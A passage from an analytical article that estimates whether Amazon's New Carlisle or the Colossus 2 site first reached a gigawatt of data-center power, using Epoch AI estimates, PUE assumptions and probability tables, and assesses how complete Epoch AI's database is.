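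The peak PUE matters as much, because with 910 MW of IT power, New Carlisle reaches a gigawatt only if that ratio is at least 1.10. Google reports an average PUE of 1.09 across its data centers, and a site that cools with outside air could be similarly efficient for much of the year. The peak should be higher than the average, so 1.2 is a reasonable assumption, but a very efficient Amazon site could have been below a gigawatt in March.

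If Epoch AI underestimated New Carlisle's power, the site reached a gigawatt earlier than estimated. It already had a gigawatt of facility power before Musk's post if the December estimate of 626 MW was about 37% too low.

A rough calculation of the odds assumes that Epoch AI's errors follow the same bell curve as in the cooling calculation for Colossus 2, that all the estimates for a given site are off by the same factor, and that the two sites' errors are unrelated.

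| First to a gigawatt | By facility power | By IT power |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | 65% | 47% |
| Colossus 2 | 34% | 44% |
| Neither has reached it yet | Less than 1% | 9% |

On the same assumptions, there is about a one in seven chance that New Carlisle passed a gigawatt of facility power before 17 January.

These odds depend on the dates and peak PUEs being correct, so the true uncertainty is larger. A seven-week delay at Buildings 12–16 would have put New Carlisle behind Colossus 2 in facility power, and Epoch AI has already moved the opening of the next two buildings by four months. The figures for Colossus 2 are probably more accurate than the calculation assumes, because they are partly based on the chip counts in SpaceX's filings. The filings also suggest the site had more IT power in June than Epoch AI estimated. Overall, New Carlisle is more likely to have been first in facility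 power, while Colossus 2 is slightly more likely to have been first in IT power.

### Sites outside the database

A third company might have passed a gigawatt before either of them, because Epoch AI's database covers only an estimated 46% of the world's working AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Epoch AI calculates this share by comparing the computing power of the sites it tracks with that of all the AI chips manufacturers have sold.

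The 99 sites in the database have a combined 15.7 GW of IT power, according to Epoch AI. If chips at untracked sites need about as much power for the same computing, those sites have about 18 GW. The interval runs from about 4 to 37 GW, and even the low end would be enough for several gigawatt sites.

Most of that capacity is probably at smaller sites. Epoch AI looks for the largest sites first, and gigawatt sites are easy to find because they need large substations or power plants and, in the United States, usually public permits. Data centers below 100 MW are much harder to find, and there are many of them. The database also leaves out most sites that opened before 2024, so it could miss an older campus since filled with AI chips.

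The growth of the database is stronger evidence. In November 2025 it had 13 sites, all in the United States, with about 15% of the AI computing capacity that manufacturers had delivered. Those 13 included the five that are largest today. None of the more than 80 sites that Epoch AI has added since has more IT power than Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta, which at 636 MW is too small to reach a gigawatt of facility power at any likely peak PUE.

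Epoch AI's data is less complete outside the United States. The Chinese site in its June data, Alibaba's Zhangbei, had about 130,000 H100-equivalents, less than half of what Colossus 2 had in January. Epoch AI also measures its coverage by computing capacity rather than power, so a site with less efficient chips could use a great deal of electricity while accounting for a small share of the world's computing. An earlier gigawatt site is therefore unlikely in the United States but harder to rule out in China.
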